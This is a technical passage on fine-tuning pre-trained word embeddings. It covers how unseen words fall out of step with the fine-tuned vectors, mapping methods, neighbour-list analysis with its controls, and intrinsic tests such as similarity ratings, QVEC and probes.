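Suppose the two-coordinate example with "good" and "bad" also has a vector for "superb", at (0.9, 0.12), and that "superb" is not in the training data. It starts almost on top of "good", at (0.9, 0.1). Fine-tuning then moves "good" and leaves "superb" behind:

| | Before | After one pass | After ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of "superb" and "good" | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
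| Probability that "good" is positive | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Probability that "superb" is positive | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The vector for "superb" is unchanged from pre-training, but the classifier makes less use of it. The classifier now identifies positive words by a large second coordinate, and "superb" has a small one.

Freezing the word vectors avoids this. Training could then change only the weight vector u, and would have to stretch it from (0, 1) to (0, 5.75) to give "good" a probability of 0.64. This would also raise "superb" to 0.67, because a change to the later layers affects every word, unlike a change to one row of the embedding layer, which affects only that row's word.

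In the example, "superb" is underused but still on the right side of the boundary between the classes. It can also end up on the wrong side if the later layers change too. Stanford's lecture notes *Word Vectors II* (2019) illustrate this with "TV", "telly" and "television". The first two words are in the training set, and fine-tuning moves both their vectors and the boundary. "Television" is only in the test set, so its vector stays where it was and the classifier now gets it wrong. The notes advise against retraining word vectors on a small data set, based on this drawing rather than an experiment.

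### Fine-tuning can still help with unseen words

Freezing is not always safer, even for the unseen words themselves. Tafforeau, Artieres and colleagues (2015), in *Adapting lexical representation and OOV handling from written to spoken language*, trained a part-of-speech tagger on calls to the Paris public transport call centre. They started from word2vec vectors learned on French Wikipedia, without stating whether they used CBOW or skip-gram. These are the percentages of unseen words that the tagger got wrong:

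| Words of training data | Unseen words in the test set | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, unseen words shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,662 | 5,025 | 34.5 | 22.5 | 21.0 |
| 10,833 | 2,159 | 17.5 | 12.4 | 11.2 |
| 23,251 | 1,540 | 15.8 | 12.9 | 12.0 |
| 521,377 | 265 | 10.6 | 9.8 | 8.7 |

Fine-tuning reduced the errors on unseen words although it left their vectors unchanged, probably because it improved the vectors of the words around them. The tagger's input includes two words on either side, and even with the smallest training set, 75% of the words in the test calls were in the training data. The tagger also received information about spelling, so it did not depend on the vector alone. Wikipedia text is also a poor match for the language of phone calls, so fine-tuning had more to correct.

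*Big Data Small Data, In Domain Out-of Domain, Known Word Unknown Word* (Qu, Ferraro and colleagues, 2015) compared several kinds of vectors, including true skip-gram vectors, and its results were less favourable to fine-tuning. On news text like the training data, the best part-of-speech tagger used fine-tuned skip-gram vectors and reached 95.9% accuracy. On web text, the best one used frozen skip-gram vectors and reached 91.0%. Qu and colleagues concluded that a system that has to work across different kinds of text should not update its vectors. Unseen words are probably part of the reason, but words are also used differently in different kinds of text, and these figures do not separate the two effects.

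### Moving an unseen word with its neighbours

The last column of the table shows a simple repair. Tafforeau and colleagues assumed that an unseen word would have moved in much the same way as its nearest neighbours in the original space, so they gave it a weighted average of their movements:

v′(t) = v(t) + Σ a(i) [v′(i) − v(i)],

where v is a vector before fine-tuning, v′ is the vector afterwards, and the sum runs over the nearest words i that were in the training data. The weights a(i) add up to 1 and are proportional to each neighbour's cosine similarity to t. The shift lowered the error at every size of training set, although on the largest the gain comes to about three of the 265 unseen words.

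Moving an unseen word along with its neighbours suits part-of-speech tagging because neighbours usually belong to the same part of speech. It suits sentiment less well because neighbours can have opposite sentiments. If "good" is the only neighbour, "superb" moves to (0.9, 0.595) and its probability of being positive rises to 0.64, as it should. But "bad" also starts out close to "superb", with a cosine similarity of 0.97, and fine-tuning moved it in the opposite direction to "good". With both neighbours, the movements nearly cancel, so "superb" ends up at (0.9, 0.127) and its probability stays at 0.53.

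### Learning the movement with a small network

Madhyastha, Bansal and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping Unseen Words to Task-Trained Embedding Spaces*, trained a small network, the mapper, to predict where fine-tuning would have put a word. Each word in the training data is a training example, with its original vector as the input and its fine-tuned vector as the target. The mapper can then be applied to words missing from that data. In the two-coordinate example, a mapper could learn from "good" and "bad" to multiply the second coordinate by 5.75. That would move "superb" to (0.9, 0.69) and give it a probability of 0.67, and its closeness to "bad" would do no harm.

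The mapper has one hidden layer of 400 units and computes

G(v) = W2 · H(W1 · v + b1) + b2,

where W1 and W2 are tables of weights, b1 and b2 are lists of constants, and H cuts off every number below −1 or above 1. For a target vector y and a prediction g, training minimises

α Σ |y(j) − g(j)| + (1 − α) Σ (y(j) − g(j))²,

summed over the entries j of the vector. The squared term punishes large misses heavily and the absolute term less so, and α sets the balance between them. A further penalty keeps the mapper's weights small. Madhyastha and colleagues write that all these weights started at zero, which can't be quite right. From that starting point gradients can change only b2, and the mapper would give every word the same vector.

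They tested the method on dependency parsing, which means finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on. In "good film", for example, "good" depends on "film". The score is the percentage of words attached to the correct word. They used GloVe vectors of 100 numbers each because these had done better than their own word2vec vectors in preliminary tests, so none of the results are for skip-gram.

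Fine-tuned vectors of rare words are unreliable, and three thresholds deal with them. The first sets how often a word must occur in the training data before the mapper learns from it. The second sets the count below which the mapper replaces a word's fine-tuned vector as well. The third sets the count below which the parser treats a word as unknown during its own training. The team set all three to the same value, and also tried mapping every word. These are average scores on development data from the web:

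| Setting | Attachment score |
|---|---|
| No mapping | 84.11 |
| All thresholds 1 (map only unseen words) | 84.89 |
| All thresholds 3 | 84.97 |
| All thresholds 5 | 84.81 |
| Map every word, other thresholds 5 | 84.14 |

Most of the gain comes from mapping the unseen words, and mapping words that occur once or twice adds very little. Mapping every word loses nearly all of the gain. The mapper captures how word vectors generally move during fine-tuning, but a frequent word's own fine-tuned vector also contains information specific to that word from the labelled data.

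For the main test, they trained the parser on newspaper text and applied it to five kinds of web text:

| Test text | Unseen share of vocabulary | All sentences | Sentences with an unseen word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 8.5% | 82.67 → 83.21 | 80.88 → 81.75 |
| Emails | 10.6% | 81.76 → 82.42 | 79.29 → 81.02 |
| Newsgroups | 10.3% | 84.68 → 85.13 | 82.54 → 83.71 |
| Reviews | 6.8% | 84.25 → 84.99 | 81.17 → 82.22 |
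| Weblogs | 8.5% | 87.73 → 88.43 | 86.43 → 87.31 |
| Average | | 84.22 → 84.84 | 82.06 → 83.20 |

All these gains are statistically significant. On newspaper text, where under 3% of the vocabulary was unseen, the score rose only from 91.85 to 92.21. The scores cover every word in a sentence, so the effect on the unseen words may well be larger.

Two features of the experiment make the gain harder to interpret. Madhyastha and colleagues tuned the mapper's settings separately for each kind of web text, using 1,000 to 2,000 labelled sentences, so the mapper had some help from the new domain that the plain parser lacked. They also don't make clear how the plain parser handled unseen words. Their discussion of the plots implies that it used the original vectors, but they describe the words as "unknown" until mapped. If the parser gave all unseen words one shared vector, part of the gain comes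 from telling those words apart.

The tuning also affects their comparison with the neighbour method, because they measured both methods on the development data they had used to tune the mapper. The mapper scored 84.97 and the neighbour method 84.54.

### Where mapping helped and where it hurt

The word "attempted" was missing from the parser's training data, and the parser got the structure wrong in a sentence about a couple who "attempted to adopt a dog". After mapping, the word's nearest neighbours were "attempting", "tried" and "attempt", and the whole parse was correct. The parser got "Try google to find the title" right before mapping and wrong afterwards. The nearest neighbours of the mapped vector for "google" were "damned", "look" and "hash", and the team suspected that the mapper had moved a noun among the verbs.

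They also plotted a few vectors in two dimensions, including those of four unseen words, "horrible", "poor", "marvelous" and "magnificent". Among the fine-tuned vectors, these four lay in a region of their own, away from all the seen words. After mapping, the four lay among seen words of similar meaning. The plot illustrates the mismatch well, but it is weak evidence that the mapping corrects it, since it shows only a handful of words and such plots distort distances. It also doesn't show that fine-tuning had separated positive words from negative ones, and training a parser gives little reason to expect that it would.

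The improvement in sentiment classification was also indirect. Madhyastha and colleagues passed the new parses to a network that combines words along the parse tree. Its accuracy on film-review sentences rose from 48.4% to 49.5% with five sentiment grades (about 24 more correct out of 2,210) and from 85.7% to 86.1% with two (about 7 more out of 1,821). They did not map the sentiment network's own word vectors, so the gain came from better parses. The result doesn't show whether mapping would help a classifier that had fine-tuned its vectors for sentiment.

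### Evidence from skip-gram vectors

Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues (2018) ran the closest test for skip-gram in *Post-Specialisation*. They changed the vectors with a dictionary-like resource instead of a labelled task, pulling synonyms together and pushing opposites apart. The resource covered only 16.6% of the skip-gram vocabulary, so they trained a deeper network to map the covered words' old vectors to their new ones, then applied it to the rest.

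To measure the effect, they removed from the resource every entry containing a word from SimLex, a test of whether words are similar in meaning, not merely related. The skip-gram vectors' correlation with human ratings was .414 without the network and .531 with it. Keeping those entries and changing the test words' vectors directly raised it to .658, so the network recovered about half of the improvement for words it had never seen. It recovered about two thirds with GloVe vectors and about a third with fastText. A purely linear map did less well, reaching at most .468 with skip-gram.

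All these repairs depend on similar words moving in similar ways, but how similarly they move varies with the task. Qu and colleagues plotted the movement of 60 skip-gram vectors during fine-tuning. Words in the same group, such as countries or days of the week, moved in fairly similar directions when the task was recognising names. When the task was dividing sentences into phrases, even the days of the week moved in very different directions, which would leave a mapper little to learn from.

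### One shared projection

A different approach is to prevent the mismatch by changing all the vectors together. Astudillo, Amir and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Word Representations from Scarce and Noisy Data with Embedding Sub-spaces*, kept the pre-trained table E frozen and learned a small table S that multiplies it. Each word enters the classifier as

S · v(w),

so every update to S moves all words at once, including the unseen ones. Their vectors came from structured skip-gram, a variant that takes word order into account, trained on 52 million tweets. S reduced each vector from 600 numbers to 10. It therefore had 6,000 weights, compared with about 126 million in the full table.

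Training S while keeping the vectors frozen clearly beat a linear classifier on the same vectors, using about 6,900 training tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral. Updating the vectors as well always made the results worse. But Astudillo and colleagues did not score unseen words separately, so the benefit may come mainly from having fewer weights to overfit. The method is also closer to ordinary freezing than it looks, because the first layer above any frozen embedding layer already transforms all words in the same way, and S makes that layer very narrow.

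The shared projection did worse than ordinary fine-tuning at part-of-speech tagging on Twitter. The team suspected that the cause was words without pretrained vectors, which had been given vectors of zeros. When they trained the vectors for those words and kept the others frozen, the method did slightly better than fine-tuning. *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing* (2017) describes the same approach with word2vec and explains that freezing the pretrained vectors keeps words seen in training close to similar unseen ones.

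### Shared unknown vectors and subwords

Many programs give all words outside the training vocabulary a single vector. As *Integrating Approaches to Word Representation* (2021) explains, this vector can be learned by replacing a small percentage of the words in a corpus with an "unknown" token, which yields a kind of average over the contexts of all words. The classifier's later layers are trained with this vector, so they match it, but "superb" and "dreadful" get the same vector if neither is in the vocabulary.

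The loss from giving all unseen words one shared vector can be large. In *A Comparative Study of Word Embeddings for Reading Comprehension*, Dhingra, Liu and colleagues (2017) compared this method with giving each unseen word its own GloVe vector, or a random one if it had none. The gap between the best and worst settings was 3% on news stories and 11% on children's books, and the shared vector did worst. Reading comprehension is an extreme case, since the answer is often a rare word. In a sentiment classifier, the other words in a text can often make up for the loss. Still, a program that builds its table from the training data alone will discard the pre-trained vectors of unseen words without warning, so it is worth checking that the program looks them up.

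Subword vectors, such as those of fastText, help in some cases. If the classifier fine-tunes the vectors of character sequences, training on "wonderful" also moves "wonderfully", which shares most of those sequences. Training on "good" does little for "superb", because their spellings have nothing in common. If the program sums the sequence vectors into one vector per word before fine-tuning, only words in the training data move, and the mismatch between seen and unseen words returns. *Generalizing Word Embeddings using Bag of Subwords* (2018) predicts pre-trained vectors from spelling. This helps with words that lack a pre-trained vector, but the unseen words discussed here already have one.

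### Testing for the problem

Overall accuracy can hide the mismatch, because unseen words are a small part of most test sets. Scoring them separately avoids this problem, and *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Contextualized Embeddings for Sequence Labeling* (2019) does so for tagging Early Modern English. For a text classifier, one can split the test texts into those with at least one unseen word and those with none, and put texts containing words that have no word2vec vector in a third group.

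The useful comparison is between frozen and fine-tuned classifiers on the same group of texts, either those with unseen words or those without. Comparing one classifier across the two groups is misleading, because texts with unseen words may be harder for other reasons, such as length or subject. If fine-tuning helps on texts without unseen words but helps less, or does harm, on texts with them, a likely cause is the mismatch between the vectors that fine-tuning changed and those it didn't. Both groups need to be large, because at 85% accuracy the standard error on 500 texts is 1.6 percentage points, more than most of the differences in question.

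A more direct test is to make some words unseen on purpose. One picks a few dozen words that matter to the task, such as "superb", removes every training text that contains any of them, and retrains the classifier. A second classifier, trained after removing the same number of other texts, is the comparison. If the first does worse on test texts with the chosen words, one can apply a mapper or freeze the vectors and measure how much of the lost performance this recovers.

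## Comparing a word's neighbours before and after fine-tuning

Listing a word's nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning is a simple way to see how its vector has changed. Readers can understand these lists without knowing the mathematics, so papers often print a few. But the lists can easily mislead, because a few well-chosen words can make almost any classifier look sensible.

### The procedure

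1. Save a copy of the embedding layer just before task training, once every row has its starting vector.
2. Train the classifier and save the layer again.
3. For each word of interest (the probe word), compute its cosine similarity to every other word in the old table and keep the k most similar words, usually ten. Do the same in the new table with the same candidate words.
4. Count how many words the two lists share.

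If A and B are the two sets of neighbours, the overlap is

|A ∩ B| / k,

the number of shared words divided by the length of a list. *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?* (2021) uses this measure to compare training runs, and averages it over the vocabulary. Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan (2019), in *Embedding Comparator*, describe a visual tool that by default takes 50 neighbours and divides by the number of distinct words in both lists together, |A ∪ B|. Two lists of ten that share four words score 0.40 on the first measure and 4/16 = 0.25 on the second, so figures from different studies may not be comparable.

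Two lists of ten words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 16,000 would share 10 × 10 / 16,000 ≈ 0.006 words on average, so even one shared word is more than expected by chance.

Overlap only measures how words move relative to one another. If a whole group of words moves together, their neighbour lists stay the same although every vector has changed. A word that doesn't appear in the fine-tuning data keeps its original vector, but its list can still change completely because its neighbours have moved.

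### Kim's table

The best-known lists come from Kim, who compared the frozen and fine-tuned channels of the two-channel network after training on SST-2. The vectors were the Google News ones, so these are CBOW results. The lists give the four nearest words by cosine similarity:

| Word | Frozen channel | Fine-tuned channel | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | good, terrible, horrible, lousy | terrible, horrible, lousy, stupid | 3 |
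| good | great, bad, terrific, decent | nice, decent, solid, terrific | 2 |
| n't | os, ca, ireland, wo | not, never, nothing, neither | 0 |
| ! | 2,500, entire, jez, changer | 2,500, lush, beautiful, terrific | 1 |
| , | decasia, abysmally, demise, valiant | but, dragon, a, and | 0 |

After fine-tuning, "good" and "bad" no longer appear in each other's lists, as one would hope. The list for "bad" otherwise hardly changed. Kim describes "good" as most similar to "bad" in the original vectors, but in the table the word nearest to "good" was "great", while the word nearest to "bad" was "good".

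After fine-tuning, "nice" replaced "great" as the nearest word to "good". In the slides for the paper, Kim presents this as the model learning how strong different adjectives are. One pair of words is weak evidence for this, especially as SST-2 has only two labels and training on it doesn't directly reward telling "good" from "great". Another possibility is that "great" is a more reliable sign of a positive review, so training moved it further.

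The vectors for the exclamation mark and the comma started as random numbers. "N't" had a pre-trained vector, which the slides call meaningless. It may have had some meaning, since its neighbours included "ca" and "wo", which come from "can't" and "won't". Fine-tuning gave "n't" a much better list, made up entirely of negative words. The exclamation mark moved close to enthusiastic adjectives, but "2,500" stayed at the top of its list, which suggests that part of the random starting vector remained. The comma's new neighbours included "but" and "and", but also "dragon". According to the slides, the network had learned the comma's role "not very well".

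The table probably overstates how differently the classifier treats these words. If each filter adds the two channels before setting negative values to zero, its output depends on the sum of the frozen and fine-tuned vectors, which is closer in direction to the original vector than the fine-tuned vector is. In the earlier two-coordinate example, adding the original vectors after one pass would raise the cosine similarity of "good" and "bad" from 0.42 to 0.75.

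### Lebret and Collobert's table

Lebret and Collobert printed longer lists, for three words, from their classifier of IMDB film reviews. They used Hellinger PCA vectors with 50 numbers each and ranked the neighbours by Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors:

| Word | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| boring | sad, silly, sublime, fancy, sober, trash, loud, ridiculous, rude, magic | crap, lame, mess, stupid, dull, horrible, rubbish, shame, awful, annoying |
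| bad | horrible, terrible, dreadful, unfortunate, amazing, awful, marvelous, wonderful, good, fantastic | terrible, stupid, boring, dull, crap, wrong, trash, shame, kinda, joke |
| awesome | spooky, awful, silly, summertime, nasty, macabre, crazy, rotten, outrageous, scary | terrific, timeless, fantastic, lovely, flawless, marvelous, eerie, lively, fantasy, surreal |

Only one of the thirty original neighbours, "terrible" for "bad", remains after fine-tuning. In Kim's table, "good" and "bad" together kept five of their eight neighbours. Lebret and Collobert's classifier had far more text to learn from. Its vectors also had fewer dimensions, and their neighbour lists were poorer before fine-tuning. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these differences mattered.

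After fine-tuning, a word's neighbours clearly match its polarity better. Five of the ten words nearest to "bad" were words of praise before fine-tuning, and none were afterwards. "Awful", "nasty" and "rotten" are no longer neighbours of "awesome". Its new neighbours "eerie" and "surreal" look odd next to "lovely", but reviewers may well use them to praise a horror film or a fantasy.

Fine-tuning blurred other distinctions. All ten original neighbours of "bad" were adjectives, but the new list includes the nouns "trash", "shame" and "joke". Predicting the label doesn't require separating nouns from adjectives, or one fault from another. A boring film and a horrible one are bad in different ways, but their reviews carry the same label, and "horrible" is now a neighbour of "boring".

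Fine-tuning destroyed some information about meaning but also added some. "Dull", the closest synonym of "boring" in either list of neighbours, appears only after fine-tuning. The original vectors put "boring" near "sublime" and "magic".

### Words that change their main sense

With their tool, Boggust and colleagues could sort the whole vocabulary by how much each word's neighbours had changed, rather than checking only obvious candidates such as sentiment words. They started a recurrent network from 300-dimensional fastText vectors, fine-tuned it on 25,000 IMDB reviews, and compared the neighbours before and after for the 4,891 words that had pre-trained vectors.

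"Bore" was one of the words that changed most. Before fine-tuning, its closest neighbours were words like "carrying", since "bore" is the past tense of "bear". Afterwards, they were "boredom", "boring" and "dull". The new vector is better for film reviews but worse for general use, because each word has only one vector and the new sense has displaced the old one.

Some words moved because of how reviewers use them. "Redeeming" became negative, probably through the phrase "no redeeming qualities", and "7" moved towards positive adjectives because reviewers give marks out of ten. "Generous" also became more negative, apparently because the training data included sentences such as "I'm being generous giving this movie 2 stars". The neighbours of "vietnam", "europe" and "cinematographer" hardly changed.

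Zhang, Wu and Dou (2018), in *Delta Embedding Learning*, found a similar shift in "not". They started from GloVe vectors, added a penalty for moving them, and focused their analysis on a model trained to answer questions about a passage. Before training, the neighbours of "not" included "good", "definitely" and "able". After training, "unable", "impossible", "lack" and "rarely" had replaced them. The published lists include only words with a positive or negative polarity, so we can't tell from them what happened to the other neighbours.

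### A politeness classifier

Politeness is harder to identify from single words than sentiment is. In *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension*, Aubakirova and Bansal (2016) trained a network like Kim's to judge whether requests between Wikipedia editors were polite. They fine-tuned word2vec vectors of 300 numbers on only 1,523 requests, and did not state whether CBOW or skip-gram had produced the vectors. They plotted the positions of some key words before and after training rather than listing neighbours.

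"Hi", "appreciate" and "great" started close together and moved closer. "Thanks" moved to a separate position on the polite side. "Please" moved away from the polite group, which the researchers attributed to the word sounding polite or impatient depending on its position. It can sound polite in the middle of a request and impatient at the start.

"Could" and "would" also moved away from the polite words, although "could you" and "would you" are standard polite openings. The network's filters read three to five words at a time, so they can learn that "would you mind" is polite and "why would you" is not without making "would" itself polite, which may explain the move. Aubakirova and Bansal also noticed that "could" and "would" had moved apart while "can" and "would" had not, and suggested that "could" might carry much stronger sentiment.

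The plot is weak evidence for that suggestion. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce 300 dimensions to the two that preserve the most variation, so two words can look close in the plot and be far apart in the full space, or the reverse. Cosine similarities computed from all 300 dimensions would have shown whether "could" and "would" really separated.

### Neutral words that take on a label

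Fine-tuning can also move a neutral word closer to words with strong sentiment. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) produced this effect on purpose in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*. They selected Amazon reviews so that every training review containing "movie" was negative and every one containing "book" was positive, then fine-tuned RoBERTa on them. Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards, they included "flawed", "disappointing" and "wasted".

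The vectors in this study were outputs of RoBERTa's last layer for a word given on its own. That layer feeds the classifier directly, so one would expect it to sort words by label more strongly than an embedding layer does. But the design is useful for word2vec vectors too. The researchers also trained on an ordinary sample of reviews and compared the results with a score based on polarity:

(1/K) Σ |f(before, i) − f(after, i)|,

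where f is a reference classifier's probability of one label for the word's i-th neighbour, and K is 100. The score for "movie" was 67.4 after training on the selected reviews and 0.09 after training on ordinary ones. For "film", which the selection had not tied to a label, it was 0.03 both times. The change in "movie" therefore came from the skewed data and not from fine-tuning as such.

The score is flawed because it compares neighbours rank by rank. It rises when a list of good and bad words merely changes order, even though the mixture is the same. Comparing the average probability over each list would avoid this.

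The same thing happens without any deliberate selection. In SST-2, 92% of the texts that mention "spielberg" are positive. After fine-tuning, the name's neighbours changed from similar-looking names such as "spiegel" and "goldberg" to words like "exquisite" and "remarkable".

### Where neighbour lists mislead

The most obvious weakness is the choice of words. In interviews with 13 people who work with embeddings, Boggust and colleagues repeatedly heard that picking words was unsystematic and could look like cherry-picking. They later asked 15 people to compare vectors trained on books from two centuries. Without the tool, nine of them looked up words they already expected to differ, and participants rarely found anything surprising. It helps to rank the vocabulary by overlap or by how far each vector moved. Zhang and colleagues ranked words by distance moved and found "neither", "bore", "lacking"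 and "worst" near the top for sentiment, but "why", "what" and "called" for answering questions. However, the top of such a ranking shows only the extremes, so a fair picture also needs typical words.

Rare words among the neighbours are another problem. In Kim's frozen channel, the film title "Decasia" was nearest to the comma only by chance, since the comma's vector was random. Every word has a nearest neighbour, even if it is far away. Among 16,000 words, the closest to a random 300-number vector would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2. Printing each neighbour's similarity and training count makes such cases easy to spot, and one can also exclude candidates with fewer than, say, 20 occurrences.

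The distance measure matters when vectors differ in length. For vectors of equal length, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance always give the same ranking. But fine-tuning lengthens some vectors and not others. In the two-coordinate example, "good" is at (0.9, 2.28) after ten passes, and the unseen word "superb" is still at (0.9, 0.12). Suppose "excellent" has reached (1.8, 4.56), in the same direction as "good" but twice as far out:

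| Neighbour of "good" | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| excellent | 1.00 | 2.45 |
| superb | 0.49 | 2.16 |

Cosine similarity ranks "excellent" as the nearest neighbour, while Euclidean distance ranks "superb" as the nearest. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* reports comparable results with cosine and several other measures, but it compares vectors from separate pre-training runs, where no task had lengthened the vectors of particular words. After fine-tuning, it is safer to check both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance.

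Neighbour lists also differ from one training run to the next. The same study trained skip-gram three times on about 28,000 sentences of *New York Times* arts coverage, changing only the random start. On average, two runs shared only four of the ten nearest neighbours of "international". Vectors from a corpus as large as Google News should be steadier, and fine-tuning runs that start from the same vectors should agree more closely. But the tables above each appear to show a single run, so the changes in them may still be partly due to chance.

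### Controls

A good comparison needs words chosen at random rather than for their interest. One can sort the vocabulary into bands by number of occurrences in the classifier's training data, for example 0, 1–5, 6–50, 51–500 and more than 500, and draw 50 words at random from each. The bands are needed because frequency affects both how far a word's vector moves and how stable its neighbours are. If "awesome" occurs 200 times, it should be compared with other words that occur about 200 times. The band of unseen words shows how much neighbour lists change when only other words' vectors have moved.

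Words unrelated to the task, such as countries, months or tools in a sentiment classifier, make a second comparison group. If their neighbour lists change as much as those of sentiment words of similar frequency, fine-tuning has disturbed the whole space, not only the part that the task uses. It helps to check that each control word is evenly spread over the labels, because a word like "spielberg" can look neutral without being so.

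To measure accidental variation, one can fine-tune five times from the same starting table and compute how much a word's neighbour lists overlap between every pair of finished tables. *Analyzing the Surprising Variability in Word Embedding Stability Across Languages* (2020) averages over pairs in this way. Suppose a word's lists before and after training overlap by 0.5 on average. If the five later lists overlap with one another by 0.9, the change is systematic. If they overlap by only 0.5, they differ from one another as much as from the original, and little can be concluded from any single list.

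The runs should differ in both the order of the training examples and the network's starting weights. *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings* (2020) found that, in simple sentiment classifiers, changing the order changed predictions about as much as changing the data used to train the word vectors. Changing the starting weights often had less effect. Repeated runs are especially important for short vectors. *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (2026) reviews earlier work on word vectors in which the stability of neighbours often levelled off at about 300 dimensions. Lebret and Collobert's vectors had only 50.

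The last control is to train the same classifier from random vectors and list the neighbours it produces. This is needed because a sensible-looking list after fine-tuning doesn't prove that any pre-trained meaning has survived. In Kim's classifier, for example, the exclamation mark had no pre-trained meaning but ended up near "lush", "beautiful" and "terrific", because all of them occur in positive reviews.

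Without this control, even striking lists can be hard to interpret. Badjatiya, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Hate Speech Detection in Tweets*, trained networks on 16,000 tweets labelled racist, sexist or neither. The neighbours of "pakistan" included "karachi" and "lahore" in the original GloVe vectors, and "murderer" and "terrorism" in the vectors from a trained network. But the team trained some networks from GloVe vectors and others from random ones, and did not specify which kind produced the list. If the network started from random vectors, it never had the link to Karachi and Lahore, so training can't have erased it.

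The most informative neighbours are those that the label cannot explain. For example, "dull" and "horrible" are both negative, so a sentiment label gives little reason to place "boring" closer to one than to the other. If "boring" is consistently closer to "dull" after fine-tuning, but not after training from random vectors, the difference probably comes from pre-training.

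## Testing and protecting general word meaning

Neighbour lists can show what fine-tuning did to a few words, but not whether it damaged general meaning, the relations between words that hold across tasks. Checking for that damage requires running tests on the embedding layer before and after training, using tests that cover much of the vocabulary and are unrelated to the task. Several such tests exist, but each can miss some kinds of damage.

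### Human similarity ratings

The most common test is the one introduced earlier, which ranks word pairs by cosine similarity and compares the ranking with human ratings. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. In WordSim353, for example, people gave "money" and "cash" 9.15 out of 10, "love" and "sex" 6.77, "lad" and "brother" 4.46, "development" and "issue" 3.97, and "stock" and "jaguar" 0.92. If the vectors rank these five pairs in the same order but swap the third and fourth, Σ d² is 2 and ρ is 0.9.

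*Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2016) gives several reasons to be wary of word similarity scores. Raters often confuse similarity with relatedness. In WordSim353, "cup" and "coffee" score higher than "car" and "train", although a cup is nothing like coffee. SimLex avoids this by counting words that are related but not similar as dissimilar. So the same vectors can get different results on different sets, as *A Survey of Word Embeddings Evaluation Methods* (2018) points out. The sets are also small, with 30 to 3,000 word pairs, and researchers rarely check whether a difference between two scores is statistically significant.

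Word frequency also affects similarity scores. Faruqui and colleagues cite a finding that the average frequency rank of a word's 1,000 nearest neighbours is about 1,000 × r^0.17, where r is the word's own rank. The average is about 2,200 for the 100th most common word and 4,800 for the 10,000th, so common words tend to have common neighbours whatever they mean. Fine-tuning moves common words further than rare ones, so it could disturb this pattern and change similarity scores for reasons unrelated to meaning.

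Fine-tuned vectors can score lower on a similarity test without becoming worse for their task. For a part-of-speech tagger, "cat" and "man" are similar because both are nouns, but vectors that reflect this score lower on the test. *Just Rank* (2022) makes the related criticism that these tests define similarity too vaguely and have little direct relevance to the tasks people use the vectors for.

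### Analogies and linguistic features

Analogy questions don't avoid these problems. If all vectors have length 1, answering "Spain is to Madrid as France is to what?" means finding the word x with the highest value of

x · v(Madrid) − x · v(Spain) + x · v(France).

The analogy test ranks words by a sum of cosine similarities, so Faruqui and colleagues extend their criticism of similarity tests to analogies. The test also counts only whether the right word comes first. Fine-tuning could bring "Paris" closer to dozens of unrelated words without changing the score, as long as none of them ranks above the right answer. Similarity and analogy scores can also favour different vectors. *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) says that CBOW does better on similarity and skip-gram on analogies.

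QVEC, a test from 2015, compares the vectors with features that linguists have assigned to words. Tsvetkov, Faruqui and Dyer (2016), in *Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations*, describe its main version, which uses a table of 4,199 nouns and verbs with 41 broad categories of meaning. Each entry is the share of a word's occurrences that annotators put in a category. "Duck", for example, has 0.31 for animals and 0.69 for verbs of motion. QVEC matches each dimension i of the vectors with at most one category j, choosing the matches that maximise

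Σ r(x(i), s(j)),

where x(i) lists the i-th number of every word's vector, s(j) lists every word's share in category j, and r is their correlation.

This sum grows with the number of dimensions, and rotating all the vectors together changes it but leaves every cosine similarity the same. To address these weaknesses, Tsvetkov and colleagues proposed QVEC-CCA, which finds the weighted combination of dimensions and the weighted combination of categories that correlate best, and uses their correlation as the score. Rotation does not change this score, but because the score reflects only that one pair of combinations, information elsewhere in the vectors can disappear without lowering it.

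Tsvetkov and colleagues also checked how well the tests predict performance in use. They trained 21 kinds of word vectors, including skip-gram and CBOW, and correlated each test's scores with accuracy in sentiment classification. The correlation was 0.93 for QVEC-CCA, 0.88 for QVEC, and 0.46 to 0.55 for three sets of similarity ratings. With only 21 kinds of vectors, the true correlation behind a measured 0.55 could easily be 0.2 or 0.8. For part-of-speech tagging, no test's correlation exceeded 0.28, and WordSim353's was −0.38. *Evaluating Word Embedding Models* (2019) argues that QVEC's hand-made features are subjective and that its scores are a poor guide to performance in other tasks.

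QVEC can miss changes made by sentiment training because its main table covers nouns and verbs, while many of the words whose vectors shift are adjectives. For example, the vector for "awful" could move anywhere without affecting the score.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on frozen vectors to predict a property such as part of speech. If it does as well on the fine-tuned vectors as on the originals, the fine-tuned vectors still contain the information about that property. Probes complement cosine similarity because they can show that information has survived even when the angles between vectors have changed. In the earlier two-coordinate example, training turned "good" and "bad" away from each other but left their first coordinate unchanged, so a probe that needed only that coordinate would work as well as before.

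A probe has to be tested on words left out of its own training. Otherwise it can memorise each word's answer, even with random vectors, as Kocmi and Bojar's tagging results show. Random vectors would not help with new words.

Probes can miss damage because they cover only the properties someone thought to test, and because they can recover information that the classifier no longer uses.

### Comparing the whole table

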